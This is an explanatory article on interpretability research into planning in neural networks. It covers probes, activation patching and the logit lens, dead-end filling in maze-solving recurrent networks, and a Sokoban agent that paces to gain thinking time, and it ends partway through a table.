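# How neural networks build plans step by step, and when that counts as search

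## Background: plans inside networks, and search versus propagation

An artificial neural network is a computer program whose behaviour comes almost entirely from numbers tuned during training. After training on puzzles, games or text, some networks compute several future moves before they output the first one. Researchers have recorded this in networks that solve mazes, an agent that plays the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, a chess network, transformers (the design behind today's language models) that find paths through graphs, and large language models, though this last case is more disputed. Often, part of the plan appears in the network's internal numbers, grows longer as the computation continues, and sometimes changes in places before the network acts.

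One explanation is that the network is searching, which means it generates candidate routes, evaluates them and chooses among them. Another possibility is what computer scientists call propagation, in which a signal spreads like water through a maze. Each location updates its value from its neighbours' values by a fixed rule until the values settle. These final values give a route, although the network never compared two routes. The exact boundary between propagation and search is disputed.

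### Activations, layers and ticks

A network receives its input as a list of numbers, such as one number per pixel of a maze picture. The first layer multiplies these numbers by its weights, adds up the products in many combinations, applies a simple function to each sum, and passes the results to the next layer, which does the same with its own weights. Training sets the weights, which then stay fixed. The numbers passed between layers are called activations. They vary with the input, and they are what researchers mean by the inside of a network.

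In networks for mazes and board games, the activations often keep the shape of the board. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) examines a Sokoban agent whose layers each keep 32 numbers for every square of an 8-by-8 board, so researchers can pick out the numbers for a particular square. In a transformer, the activations are instead arranged by token (a word or piece of a word), and each token has a list of numbers that successive layers revise.

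A recurrent network sends its activations through the same layers more than once. Each pass is a tick, and the activations carried from one tick to the next are the network's hidden state. The Sokoban agent has three layers and runs three ticks before each move. Bush and colleagues also made it stand still for the first five moves of an episode, which gave it fifteen extra ticks before it had to act. They call these enforced pauses thinking steps. Because the ticks share weights, an operation that training has found once is available at every tick. An ordinary network has separate weights in each layer, so if solving a maze takes the same operation ten times in a row, training has to find that operation ten times.

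A plan here means an internal representation of a sequence of future actions, or of their effects, that influences what the network does. Suppose that a maze network keeps one number per cell, and that this number is high exactly when the cell lies on the route the network will output. These numbers carry information about later moves, but they count as a plan only if changing them also changes the moves. If the high numbers reach from the goal only halfway to the start, the plan is partial because it does not yet connect the present situation to the goal. Bush and colleagues credit an agent with planning only if it also evaluates its plans by predicting their consequences.

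### Reading activations, and tampering with them

Nobody can see a plan by staring at 32 numbers. The usual instrument is a probe, a small classifier that researchers train to read one chosen fact out of a network's activations. They run the finished network on many inputs, store the activations h at some layer, note the correct answer for each input, and fit

prediction = g(W·h + b)

where W and b are the probe's own weights and g turns the resulting scores into a choice among classes. In the Sokoban work one probe received the 32 numbers for a square and had to name one of five classes: the next box to leave this square will go up, down, left or right, or no box will ever leave it again. If a probe of this sort does well on inputs it has not met before, the fact was there to read. Applying it after every tick gives something like a film of the plan.

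If a probe is a powerful classifier, it could solve a maze from activations that merely copy the maze's walls, and so produce a plan that the network never had. Bush and colleagues guarded against this by using very small probes (160 parameters for the single-square version) and by training identical probes on the raw board. Only accuracy beyond that of the raw-board probes can be credited to the network.

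Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a different check. They gave the inputs random labels, so that a probe could succeed only by memorising, and defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the random one. On part-of-speech tagging, a probe on the second layer of the language model ELMo was about as accurate as a probe on a random representation, but far more selective. Belinkov (2021), in the review *Probing Classifiers*, notes that linear probes tend to have high selectivity and non-linear probes low selectivity, which is one reason most work on plans uses linear probes. However, low accuracy from a linear probe proves little, because the network may hold the information in a form that the probe cannot read.

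Even a selective probe shows only that information is present in a network's activations. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of methods for studying networks' internals, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out that activations can hold leftover information from earlier processing that no later layer uses. They recommend using probes to generate hypotheses and then testing those hypotheses with other experiments.

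Those experiments are causal interventions: researchers change chosen activations or weights and watch what happens to the output. The simplest is erasure. If w is the direction along which a probe reads a fact, then

h′ = h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w

leaves the activations as they were except that this direction now reads zero. If the network's performance collapses, it depended on something along w. If nothing happens, one has learned less than one might think, because the network may keep a second copy elsewhere or reach the same answer by another path.

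Researchers can also add information to a network's activations. Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one, added the probe's vector for "never" to the activations at squares on the short route, and checked whether the agent took the long one. They repeated the experiment with random vectors of similar length. In the levels where the agent itself had two ways to walk, the random vectors produced the detour in roughly three runs out of ten, so a success rate from this kind of experiment means little without a control.

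The third technique, activation patching, copies activations from one run into another. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026), which describes a teaching tool for people without a machine-learning background, gives an example. A language model completes a sentence about the Colosseum's city with "Rome". The experimenter runs the sentence again, but at layer 20 replaces one activation with the one the model computed for the word "Tower" in a sentence about the Eiffel Tower. The model now answers "Paris", so in this context patching that single activation was enough to transfer the answer.

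The logit lens applies a network's own output stage to an intermediate layer to see what the network would answer there. In a language model, the output stage is a matrix W_U that turns the last layer's activations into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The lens computes W_U·h for an earlier layer's activations h. It needs no training and works on any network whose layers store their results in a compatible format, including some that output chess moves. In the same example, at the activation that Lincroft and colleagues moved, the lens ranks "France" first and "Paris" only third, yet the patched model outputs "Paris". A lens reading is therefore a hint about what an activation holds, and the top-ranked token need not be the one that matters in later layers.

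The lens can also fail outright. Belrose and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, found that it works poorly on the models BLOOM and OPT 125M, and that on GPT-Neo-2.7B it favours certain vocabulary items until the end of the network. Their tuned lens learns a small correction for each layer to bring the reading as close as possible to the network's final output. Barez and colleagues warn that this correction may hide intermediate steps and give readings that resemble the final answer, which would make a plan look finished too early. They also describe a newer variant, the Jacobian lens, which estimates how an activation affects the model's output at the current position and all later ones, so it is suited to detecting words the model is preparing well ahead.

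### One small maze

Researchers compare these networks with old algorithms that are simple enough to run by hand, for example on a maze with six cells. One corridor leads from the start S through A to a dead end at B. The other leads from S through C and D to the goal G.

```
B --- A --- S --- C --- D --- G
```

Flood-fill marks every location reachable from a starting point, moving one step further each round. If it starts at the goal, G, then G gets 0, D gets 1 in the first round, and C, S, A and B get 2, 3, 4 and 5 in the rounds that follow. The path from S to the goal is found by moving to a lower-numbered neighbour at each step, so the first move is to C (2) rather than A (4). *Wavefront propagation algorithms* (LaValle, 2020), a section of a planning textbook, explains that no number needs correcting because, when every step counts equally, flood-fill reaches each location by a shortest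 path. The total work grows in proportion to the number of locations.

Dead-end filling instead repeatedly erases any cell that has just one open neighbour, except the start and the goal. It erases B, which touches only A. A then touches only S, so it erases A too. No other cell qualifies, which leaves S, C, D and G. The method finds this path without computing distances or generating candidate routes. It still takes time, because A becomes a dead end only after B is gone, and a long blind corridor fills in one cell per round. Some trained maze networks do something very close to this.

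Depth-first search follows one path as far as it will go. If it tries A first, it visits S, A and B, finds nowhere new to go, returns to S, and then visits C, D and G. It holds one candidate path at a time: first S-A, then S-A-B, and after the return to S, S-C and its extensions. Removing the failed end of a path and extending an alternative from an earlier point is called backtracking. The search could also have tried C first, because the order in which it tries actions is arbitrary, as LaValle notes in *Depth first*, another section of the textbook.

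Now open a door between B and D.

```
        S --- A
        |     |
        C     B
        |     |
        +- D -+
           |
           G
```

The maze has a loop. Every cell except G has at least two open neighbours, and G is exempt, so dead-end filling erases nothing and leaves both routes. Flood-fill from G now gives D = 1, B and C = 2, and S and A = 3, and the descent from S still finds the three-step route through C and D. Depth-first search that tries A first reaches the goal in four steps, by S, A, B, D, G, and stops there unless it has a rule for comparing routes.

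The procedure a network has learned affects how it handles problems unlike those it was trained on. On mazes without loops, dead-end filling and flood-fill always output the same route, so a network trained only on such mazes could get a perfect score with either. If opening a door then creates a loop, a network that uses dead-end filling fails, while one that uses flood-fill still works. The difference matters more for networks that act in the world. In an unfamiliar situation, a network that generates and compares ways to reach a goal may find one that nobody foresaw, whether welcome or harmful, while a network with a stock of fitted responses is more likely to fail. AI safety researchers call a trained network that itself carries out an optimisation a mesa-optimiser, and some of the work on maze and puzzle networks began as an attempt to find an example small enough to analyse in detail.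 But success on unfamiliar problems doesn't show that a network compares whole routes, since flood-fill handles loops without doing so.

### Value iteration, and why step-by-step growth is weak evidence

Flood-fill has a more general relative that matters a great deal for networks. Value iteration gives each state s (here, each cell) a value V(s), the total reward available from there under the best choices, and computes it by applying one rule over and over:

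V(s) = max over actions of [reward + V(next state)]

The rule works because any tail end of a best route is itself a best route. LaValle calls this the principle of optimality in *Optimal Fixed-Length Plans*. Suppose each step in the original maze has a reward of −1 and V(G) is fixed at 0. Every other cell also starts at 0, and each round updates those cells all at once from the previous round's values.

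| Round | D | C | S | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| 2 | −1 | −2 | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| 3 | −1 | −2 | −3 | −3 | −3 |
| 4 | −1 | −2 | −3 | −4 | −4 |
| 5 | −1 | −2 | −3 | −4 | −5 |

A sixth round changes nothing. The values are the negatives of the flood-fill distances. If the cells start at minus infinity instead of 0, the two procedures also agree after every round. Only D and G have finite values after round one, C joins them after round two, and so on to B. The minus sign reflects different conventions in two fields. *Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning* (Georgiev, Timperi and colleagues, 2026) explains that planning research usually minimises a cost and stops at the goal, while reinforcement learning (training by reward) usually maximises reward over an endless horizon and discounts later rewards.

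The general form, which appears for instance in *Memory Augmented Control Networks* (2017), allows for chance and for discounting:

V_{k+1}(s) = max_a [ r(s,a) + γ Σ_{s′} T(s′|s,a) V_k(s′) ]

Here k counts the rounds, T(s′|s,a) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′, and γ is the discount factor. When outcomes are deterministic and γ = 1, this is the rule above. With γ = 0.9, the five values settle at −1, −1.9, −2.71, −3.44 and −4.10. Their order and the route stay the same, but a researcher probing for whole-number distances would find slightly uneven spacing.

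In *Value Iteration Networks*, Tamar and colleagues (2016) noticed that a round of value iteration has the same structure as a standard piece of neural network. A convolution, a layer that applies one set of weights to a small window around every location, computes the bracketed sum for each action. A second operation keeps the largest sum at each location. Repeating the pair K times with shared weights performs K rounds. Tamar and colleagues designed their network to do this, but a network not designed for planning also has the parts it would need, and training might assemble them.

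In a network with windows of three cells by three, information moves at most one cell per layer or round, so the activations at the start cannot reflect a goal thirty cells away until thirty layers or rounds have run. Any such network that solves the maze will form its solution gradually, whatever method it uses, so a route that lengthens from round to round is only weak evidence of search. Transformers don't have this limit, because attention lets one position read directly from distant ones, so gradual growth in a transformer must have some other explanation.

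### The textbooks call it search anyway

Standard terminology counts both depth-first search and flood-fill as search, so it doesn't support calling the first search and the second propagation. LaValle's *General Forward Search* gives one template for a whole family of algorithms. States are unvisited, alive (visited, but possibly with unvisited neighbours) or dead. The algorithm keeps the alive states in a queue, takes one out, checks whether it is the goal, and adds its unvisited neighbours to the queue. According to LaValle, the only significant difference between search algorithms is how they sort the queue. Taking out the newest state first gives depth-first search, and taking out the oldest first gives breadth-first search. LaValle's *Breadth first* explains that this second method exhausts all plans of k steps before it looks at any plan of k + 1, and so progresses in a series of wavefronts.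 Flood-fill spreads in the same wavefronts. Poole and Mackworth's *Artificial Intelligence: foundations of computational agents* also lists breadth-first search among the "uninformed" search strategies, which take no account of where the goal lies.

One can argue that a network that floods a maze is searching it, because every numbered cell stands for a shortest path from that cell to the goal, and comparing 4 with 2 at S is a choice between two candidates. One can also argue that it isn't, because no cell ever holds a route, and the rule that gives A its 4 would run identically even if no path from S were needed. Breadth-first search keeps a list of what to look at next, whereas value iteration has no list and recomputes the entire maze every round, as LaValle notes in *Dijkstra Revisited*. But that is a difference in bookkeeping, and it seems a weak reason to say that one system looks for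 a way to the goal and the other does not.

Watching the process does not settle the question either. If a depth-first search happens to try C first, it visits S, C, D and G without backtracking, and a recording of that run shows a route growing one cell at a time, just as the wave of a flood-fill does. The recording is more informative if the search tries A first, because the stretch S-A-B appears and then vanishes, but dead-end filling also makes A and B vanish.

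## Maze-solving recurrent networks that fill in dead ends

Several groups have trained recurrent networks on pictures of mazes, and at least one of these networks behaves very much like dead-end filling. *The Uncanny Similarity of Recurrence and Depth* (2021) introduced the task. The input is an image with white corridors, black walls, a green start and a red goal. The output labels each pixel 1 if it is on the route and 0 otherwise, and a maze counts as solved only if every pixel is right. The training data contain only finished routes, so they do not determine how a network finds the route.

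*Can You Learn an Algorithm?* (Schwarzschild, Borgnia and colleagues, 2021) describes the maze generator, which starts with every wall in a grid closed and opens walls along a random depth-first walk until the walk has visited every cell. The resulting mazes have no loops, so exactly one route joins any two points, and training never requires a network to choose a shorter route over a longer one.

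### Running the same block for longer

Schwarzschild and colleagues trained a network whose first layer turns the maze image into a stack of activations. A block of four convolutional layers then transforms that stack repeatedly with the same weights, and each pass through the block is one tick. Three final layers turn the result into two scores per pixel, one for and one against the pixel being on the route. After training on 50,000 mazes of size 9×9 with 20 ticks, the network solved about half of a set of 13×13 mazes. When it ran for five more ticks with the same weights, it solved over 70%.

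If such a network runs much longer than it did in training, however, its output deteriorates. Bansal, Emam and colleagues (2022), in *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks*, call this overthinking, and they made two changes to prevent it. One, which they call recall, feeds the maze image back in at every tick:

φ_n = r([φ_{n−1}, x])

Here φ_n is the hidden state after tick n, x is the image, r is the repeated block, and the square brackets mean the two inputs are stacked. In the older design the image enters only once, so the hidden state has to carry the position of every wall through every tick, and a small distortion per tick adds up over a thousand ticks.

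The other change is the progressive loss, which alters how training scores the network. For each batch of mazes, the training program runs the network for a random number of ticks n without learning from them, then for a random number k of further ticks, and scores the output. The sum n + k never exceeds a maximum m, which was 30. The full loss is

L = (1 − α)·L_m + α·L_prog

where L_m scores an ordinary run of m ticks and L_prog scores the run of n + k. An operation that helps only on the fifth tick, say, is of little use under this loss, because the scored stretch can begin at any point. Training favours a step that improves whatever state it starts from. For mazes the best value of α was only 0.01, so a light dose was enough.

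Bansal and colleagues trained every version on 9×9 mazes and recorded its best accuracy on larger ones. They excluded networks that had not reached 99% accuracy on the training mazes, including one in five of the networks with recall.

| Network | 13×13 mazes | 59×59 mazes |
|---|---|---|
| Separate weights in every layer | 38.2% | 0% |
| Repeated block | 85.6% | 0% |
| Repeated block, progressive loss | 86.1% | 0% |
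| Repeated block, recall | 99.9% | 82.7% |
| Repeated block, recall and progressive loss | 99.9% | 97.3% |

Without recall, no network solved any 59×59 mazes. Adding the progressive loss to recall raised the average accuracy and shrank the spread between runs from 15 percentage points to less than one. Bansal and colleagues also tried a loss that weighted later ticks more heavily to penalise long run times. Networks trained with it solved more than 99% of the training mazes and 93.8% of 33×33 mazes, but no 59×59 mazes. A network can therefore do well on moderately larger mazes without having learned a procedure that works at any size.

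The best networks solved 74 of 100 mazes of size 201×201 in 2,000 ticks, and 20 of the 26 failures had one wrong pixel out of 166,464. One of these networks also solved an 801×801 maze. Bansal and colleagues give the length of that run as 20,000 ticks in their main text and 10,000 in a caption. The 20,000 figure matches their stated depth of 100,004 layers, since each tick has five layers (four in the block and one that merges in the image) and four more lie outside the loop.

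Each tick applies five layers, so information moves at most five pixels per tick. A maze cell is two pixels wide, so a route that winds through thousands of cells needs a thousand ticks or more just to cover the distance, whatever method the network uses.

The training recipe does not always produce such a network, so findings about "the" maze network are findings about particular trained copies. Esteves, Vasco and Melo (2024), in *NeuralSolver*, trained the design of Bansal and colleagues ten times. The runs averaged 91% on 59×59 mazes with a standard deviation of 27 points, about what nine near-perfect runs and one failure would give. *NeuralSolver*'s own recurrent solver has about a fifteenth as many weights and reached 100% in all ten runs.

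### The output, tick by tick

The output layers can run after any tick, so no probe is needed to watch the solution form. In an example from Schwarzschild and colleagues, using a network without recall, the output at tick 4 shows two routes leading away from the red square. Over the next ticks the pixels on the correct route grow brighter and the others fade, and at tick 7 the output matches the answer. It stays correct for two ticks, then a few pixels flip to wrong values at tick 9.

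When two routes lead out of one square and one later disappears, the network may have been comparing two candidate paths, or it may still have been filling in a dead end.

Better evidence comes from a researcher who trained the design with recall on 9×9 mazes, ran it on a 33×33 maze and plotted the output for 40 ticks. The plot gives each pixel one number, the score for "route" minus the score for "not route". The researcher read the following procedure off these pictures:

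1. Give the start and the goal a positive mark, and give every dead end a negative one.
2. Spread the marks along the corridors, a little further at each tick.
3. At a junction, hold off until all but one of the corridors that meet there have brought a mark. If any of these marks is positive, the junction becomes positive. If all are negative, it becomes negative.

The rule for junctions does most of the work, as a small maze shows.

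```
S --- J --- D --- E --- G
      |
      B --- C
```

| Round | S | J | D | E | G | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | + | | | | + | | − |
| 1 | + | | | + | + | − | − |
| 2 | + | + | + | + | + | − | − |

J is next to S, but it stays blank in round 1 because only one of its three neighbours had a mark in round 0. If J had copied the positive mark at once, the mark could have spread into the side branch. By round 2, B has a negative mark, so two of the three neighbours are marked and J becomes positive. In a maze without loops, this process never gets stuck. Each of the network's ticks does more than one of these rounds, but the order of events is the same.

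The researcher worked out this method before learning that it was already known as dead-end filling. The network's marks are an addition to the textbook version, which only erases. The network is a mesa-optimiser in a weak sense, since it will connect any two endpoints, but the researcher judged its range of goals too narrow for it to be very informative about more capable systems.

Pictures from one run are weak evidence on their own, but others saw something similar. *Understanding mesa optimization using toy models*, a note on another project, reports that a recurrent convolutional network trained on maze images seems to discard, at each step, every cell with only one remaining neighbour, except the start and the goal. Esteves and colleagues used a variant of the task in which the network outputs only the next move. They mapped which parts of the hidden state had reached their final values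 and found that the dead ends did so first. In one example, only the correct route was still changing by tick 90. In another, the network output the right move before the whole route was visible on the map.

### Loops give the method away

Every correct method gives the same picture for a loop-free maze, so only mazes with loops can show which method a network uses. In *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks* (2024, revised 2026), Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues made mazes with loops by opening each closed wall with a small probability p. They tested DT-Net, their name for a network that Bansal and colleagues had trained.

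DT-Net's accuracy dropped steeply as soon as p rose above zero, and running it for more than 30 ticks made no difference. When it failed, it left the loops in its output as part of the route, as dead-end filling does. Knutson and colleagues then programmed dead-end filling and compared its output with DT-Net's on 143,000 mazes of various sizes and values of p. The outputs matched on 98.8% of the mazes, including those that both methods got wrong.

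The shared errors are the main evidence that DT-Net fills in dead ends. A network can fail on a maze with loops in many ways, and one that matched dead-end filling only on right answers could have been using flood-fill. Knutson and colleagues also trained a different recurrent network, IT-Net, on loop-free mazes. On two mazes with loops that they show, IT-Net output a single route each time, once a shortest one and once a route of length 11 where the shortest was 8. So training on loop-free mazes doesn't determine which method a network learns, and DT-Net's errors are evidence about DT-Net in particular.

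The marking procedure above does not quite predict this behaviour. Suppose the route enters a loop at one junction and leaves it at another. Each junction has a mark from one side and needs a second, which could come only around the loop, so neither gets it and the cells between them would stay blank. DT-Net outputs these cells as route, which suggests that "route" is its default for any corridor cell that no negative mark has reached.

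### Why "partially"

Knutson and colleagues also noticed that the start is always at a dead end in the training mazes, so they tested DT-Net on mazes where the start could be anywhere. This change doesn't affect textbook dead-end filling, which never erases the start cell. But DT-Net's accuracy on 9×9 mazes fell from 1.00 to 0.72, even though these mazes had no loops and were no larger than those in training. The failure rate stayed about the same on larger mazes, and it rose with the number of corridors that met at the start.

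The marking procedure offers a partial explanation for the failure. Plain dead-end filling solves the corridor B–A–S–C–D–G from the background. With marks, S is positive and B is negative, so A has one neighbour of each sign. The junction rule then makes A positive, which adds a false stub to the route. In the training mazes, S had only one neighbour, so this conflict never arose. The wrong pixels do often lie at the start or right beside it. But some of DT-Net's outputs lack large pieces of the correct route, and the rule as stated would only add cells, so the failure must have another cause too.

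Knutson and colleagues asked whether networks like this one learn an algorithm, which they define as a correct and interpretable method that scales to harder problems, and they answered "partially". DT-Net matches dead-end filling, solving loop-free mazes and failing on mazes with loops, but only when the start is a dead end. Their 98.8% figure measures agreement on final answers, which they call emulating an algorithm. This is weaker than matching the algorithm's intermediate states step by step. They suspect that such networks learn the simplest procedure that fits the training data, and they connect this with what safety researchers call goal misgeneralisation, in which a system stays competent in new situations but pursues something other than what its trainers intended.

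The other network they tested, PI-Net, comes from Anil and colleagues (2022). DT-Net runs for a chosen number of ticks, while PI-Net looks for a hidden state that its repeated block leaves unchanged and computes its answer from that state. PI-Net agreed with dead-end filling on far fewer mazes than DT-Net did. Much of the disagreement was slight. Many of its outputs look like dead-end filling with parts of the route missing, especially on large mazes and mazes with many loops. A test that requires identical pixels counts these outputs as failures, the same as outputs with nothing in common. However, no known method produces such gaps, so the resemblance does not show what PI-Net computes.

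PI-Net's results also depended on the routine that looks for the unchanging state. PI-Net failed on every 49×49 maze when one of the routine's memory settings was 40, apparently the original value. When Knutson and colleagues raised the setting to 1,000, PI-Net solved nearly all of the smaller mazes, but its accuracy still declined beyond 59×59. When the start was not a dead end, PI-Net's accuracy fell from 1.00 to 0.94, a smaller drop than DT-Net's.

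### A few loops in the training data

If the networks fail on loops because their training mazes had none, adding some loops to them should help. Knutson and colleagues trained new copies of DT-Net and IT-Net on 9×9 mazes with various values of p. A very small p was enough, with overall accuracy jumping between p = 0 and p = 0.01. A 9×9 maze is a 5×5 grid of rooms with 16 closed walls, so at p = 0.01 about one training maze in seven contains a loop.

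The new networks did better on mazes with loops but worse on mazes larger than those in training, and the drop on larger mazes grew with p. Their outputs varied more, and Knutson and colleagues could not match them to any algorithm. They suggest that the loops led DT-Net to another class of methods, which it learned only approximately. Dead-end filling depends only on how many open neighbours a cell has. A method that picks one side of a loop has to compare distances, which may be harder to learn precisely enough to work over thousands of ticks.

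### An answer that settles while the hidden state does not

Bansal and colleagues measured how much the hidden state changes from one tick to the next. In networks with recall, the change shrank over time, and they concluded that these networks converge to a fixed point, a state that further ticks do not change. Knutson and colleagues examined much later ticks, 3,001 to 3,400, on 100 mazes of each size. DT-Net's hidden state alternated between two values on 79 of the 9×9 mazes and had reached a fixed point on only 15. It alternated on all 100 of the 39×39 mazes. A few mazes produced more complicated cycles.

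DT-Net's hidden state kept changing, but this didn't harm its answers. With 3,000 ticks, it solved every loop-free test maze up to 99×99 that started at a dead end, while PI-Net, whose hidden state always settled, made mistakes on large ones. The output layers reduce 128 numbers per pixel to two, so two different hidden states can give the same picture. A program that waited for DT-Net's hidden state to stop changing before reading the answer would never stop. Researchers who look for propagation by checking whether values settle need to check the marks, which settle in DT-Net while something else in the activations keeps changing.

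### Disturbing the network halfway

Bansal and colleagues also interfered with their networks during a run, using 13×13 mazes. The network with recall and the progressive loss solved an undisturbed maze in about 22 ticks on average. It still solved all the test mazes under each of these disturbances, while networks without recall solved none:

- Random noise, added to the hidden state after the first tick, raised the average to 25 ticks.
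- Setting the hidden state to zero left it at about 22. (The main text places this after tick 50 and an appendix at the first tick.)
- Replacing the hidden state after tick 50 with one from a different maze raised it to 29.

In another test, the goal was moved two steps closer to the start after tick 50, and the networks with recall corrected the route within a few ticks.

These results are weaker evidence than Bansal and colleagues thought for the idea that the networks keep comparing their solution with the problem. Setting the hidden state to zero amounts to a restart, because recall supplies the maze again at the next tick. The average stayed at 22 ticks, as a restart would predict. This shows that the network does not depend on its first layer's encoding of the image, but it is little evidence that the network corrects mistakes. Moving the goal was also an easy test, because the new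 route is part of the old one. The old end of the route became a dead end, so plain dead-end filling would erase the two surplus cells and stop. Moving the goal into a corridor that the network had already marked as a dead end would have been a harder test.

Swapping in the hidden state from another maze is the most informative of these tests. A program that only erases cells could not recover from it, because cells erased for the other maze would stay erased, including some that the present maze needs. DT-Net's relatives recover, so they must be able to turn a negative cell positive again, and positive marks spreading from the start and the goal would do that. Recovery took longer than starting from nothing, as expected if the old marks had to be overwritten. But a fixed local rule that recomputes every cell from the walls and neighbouring marks at each tick would also recover, as value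 iteration does if its values are scrambled halfway through. Recovery therefore shows that the image drives the computation throughout, but it does not require the network to check a finished route against the maze.

### The same method in eighteen weights

*Classical Energies Learn to Reason 1,000× Faster than Looped Models* (Hoover, Blayney and Whittington, 2026) describes a far smaller system, CRAM, trained on solved 30×30 mazes without loops. CRAM assigns an energy, a single number, to every way of labelling the cells as on or off the route. Training lowers the energy of correct solutions and raises that of wrong ones. To solve a new maze, CRAM starts with every open cell on and changes one cell at a time to lower the energy. Each change switches off a dead-end cell. The maze version has 18 weights, took 0.13 seconds to train, and solved every test maze.

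A toy example shows how lowering an energy can fill in dead ends. Suppose that each cell that is on adds 1.5 to the energy, and each pair of neighbouring cells that are both on subtracts 1. Switching off a cell with one such neighbour removes 1.5 and adds back 1, so the energy falls by 0.5. Switching off a cell in the middle of a corridor removes 1.5 and adds back 2, so the energy rises and the cell stays on. If the start and the goal cannot be switched off, dead-end corridors disappear from their tips inward, while the route and any loops remain. Hoover and colleagues found that three weights set by hand are enough to solve every maze in the test set.

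On these mazes, CRAM fills in dead ends. It starts from a candidate solution and uses an energy to identify which changes are improvements, so it is understandable to call the procedure a search. But a rule that counts neighbours could replace the energy without changing a single move. That rule is propagation by the definition used here, although it is hard to say at what point the procedure would stop being a search.

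Based on this result, Hoover and colleagues caution that a perfect score on these mazes shows only that a system has learned a few rules about pairs of cells. Looped networks with up to 27 million weights averaged between 40% and 99% on the same mazes. Maze-Hard, another benchmark, requires more because the answer depends on each cell's distance to the goal. CRAM's basic energy has no variable for storing this distance, so Hoover and colleagues had to add internal variables before CRAM could solve nearly all of the 1,000 test mazes.

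## The Sokoban agent: plans read out at each tick

The maze networks learned from pictures of finished routes, while Sokoban agents learn only from a game score. In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes around a walled grid until every box stands on a target. Walking into a box pushes it one square ahead if that square is free. The player cannot pull a box or push two at once. Most of the research uses levels with four boxes and four targets on an 8-by-8 board.

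The player can't pull boxes, so some pushes are irreversible. A box in a corner is stuck because the player would have to stand inside a wall to move it, but other mistakes only become apparent later.

```
agent   box 1   target 1   ·   ·   ·   box 2   target 2
```

Suppose the floor around the agent and box 1 is open, and target 1 is the entrance to a dead-end corridor that contains box 2 and target 2. Pushing box 1 one square to the right puts it on target 1 and earns a reward, but it also plugs the corridor, so the agent can't reach box 2 for the rest of the level. To solve the level, the agent has to push box 1 aside, walk in, push box 2 onto target 2, come back out, and only then push box 1 onto target 1. The longer the corridor, the more moves ahead the agent has to look to see why it needs this detour.

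### A network with no rules built in

*An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (Guez, Mirza and colleagues, 2019) introduced the network that later work analyzed, called DRC, for Deep Repeated ConvLSTM. An LSTM is a recurrent unit that keeps a memory and uses learned gates to control what enters and leaves it. A ConvLSTM does this for every square of the board, with the same weights everywhere and a window of 3×3 squares. DRC(3,3) has three layers and runs for three ticks per move, so it does nine rounds of computation between moves.

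Every layer receives the board again at every tick, as in the maze networks with recall, and the top layer's output feeds the bottom layer at the next tick. Each layer also receives averages and maxima over the whole board. Most information still travels one square per layer, but these summaries send a coarse signal to every square at once.

The network outputs a probability for each move and an estimate v of the reward still to come. During training, a program lets it play, compares v with the reward g that actually followed a move, and shifts the weights in the direction

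(g − v) · ∇ log π(a)

where π(a) is the probability that the network gave to the move. A move that turned out better than the estimate becomes more likely. Finishing a level brings 10 points, pushing a box onto a target brings 1, pushing it off again costs 1, and every move costs 0.01. Researchers call this training model-free because the network gets no rules, no simulator and no search program.

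After a billion moves of training, DRC(3,3) solved 99% of unseen levels from the ordinary set. A value iteration network, which has a planning procedure built into its structure, solved 56% after Guez and colleagues adapted it to the game.

### Extra time, and an agent that paces

Guez and colleagues judged planning by behaviour. One criterion was that a planner should do better with more time. They made trained agents stand still for up to ten moves at the start of each level, and the agents solved about 5% more of the medium levels (levels that a weaker network had failed ten times in a row). A plainer LSTM, whose memory is not laid out like the board, did not improve.

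In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained their own DRC(3,3) for two billion moves and found much the same effect. Six thinking steps raised the success rate on medium levels by 4.7%, and going beyond sixteen lowered it slightly. Levels that the agent solved only with more thinking steps tended to have longer optimal solutions. On the levels that it solved with six thinking steps but not with none, the agent without thinking steps put its first box on a target about four moves too early, which is the mistake that ruins the corridor level above.

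Most of the effect appeared within the first 70 million moves of training, and it grew a little until about 200 million. It then held steady on hard levels and slowly shrank on medium ones. Taufeeque and colleagues suspect that the agent had learned when to take extra time by itself on medium levels, so outside help added less.

They found a behaviour that would do this. The agent sometimes walks in a small circle, touching no box, and ends where it began. Every move costs points, so an agent that already had its solution should never do this. On medium levels they counted 13,702 such cycles, most of which began in the first five moves. They then tested whether the cycles serve to buy ticks:

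- Six thinking steps at the start removed about 75% of the early cycles.
- When the agent was about to walk a cycle of N moves, they made it stand still for N moves instead. In at least 60% of levels it then followed the same path as before for 30 moves or more.
- They retrained the agent with a "stand still" action that cost less than walking. The cheaper this action was, the more the agent used it, while the total time spent in cycles, standing still included, hardly changed.

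The test with the lower-penalty action is the most informative, because an agent that circled by accident would have no reason to switch to standing still. Some cycles probably are accidents, since a quarter of the early ones remained after the six thinking steps. Still, pacing makes it likely that training rewarded the benefit of extra ticks, and that the benefit is not a quirk of the laboratory procedure. These results don't show what the agent uses the extra ticks for.

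### Arrows on a map

To find out, Bush and colleagues looked inside a DRC(3,3) that they had trained for 250 million moves and that solved 97.3% of unseen levels. They guessed that a Sokoban plan would take the form of facts about single squares, and chose two:

- *Agent approach direction*: the direction from which the agent will next step onto this square, or "never".
- *Box push direction*: the direction in which the next box to leave this square will go, or "never".

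The labels record what the agent did in the rest of the episode, so a probe that scores well is predicting this agent's behaviour, including its mistakes, rather than the correct solution. The labels also change during the episode, and a square's label becomes "never" once the agent has stepped onto it for the last time.

"Never" is the right answer for most squares, so a probe that always predicted it would be useless despite its high accuracy. Bush and colleagues used the macro F1 score instead. For each class, precision P is the fraction of the probe's predictions of that class that are correct, and recall R is the fraction of true cases that the probe identifies. The class's score is 2PR/(P + R), and macro F1 is the unweighted average over the five classes, so "up" counts as much as "never". The macro F1 scores are as follows.

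| Probe reads | Agent direction, one square | Agent direction, 3×3 patch | Box direction, one square | Box direction, 3×3 patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
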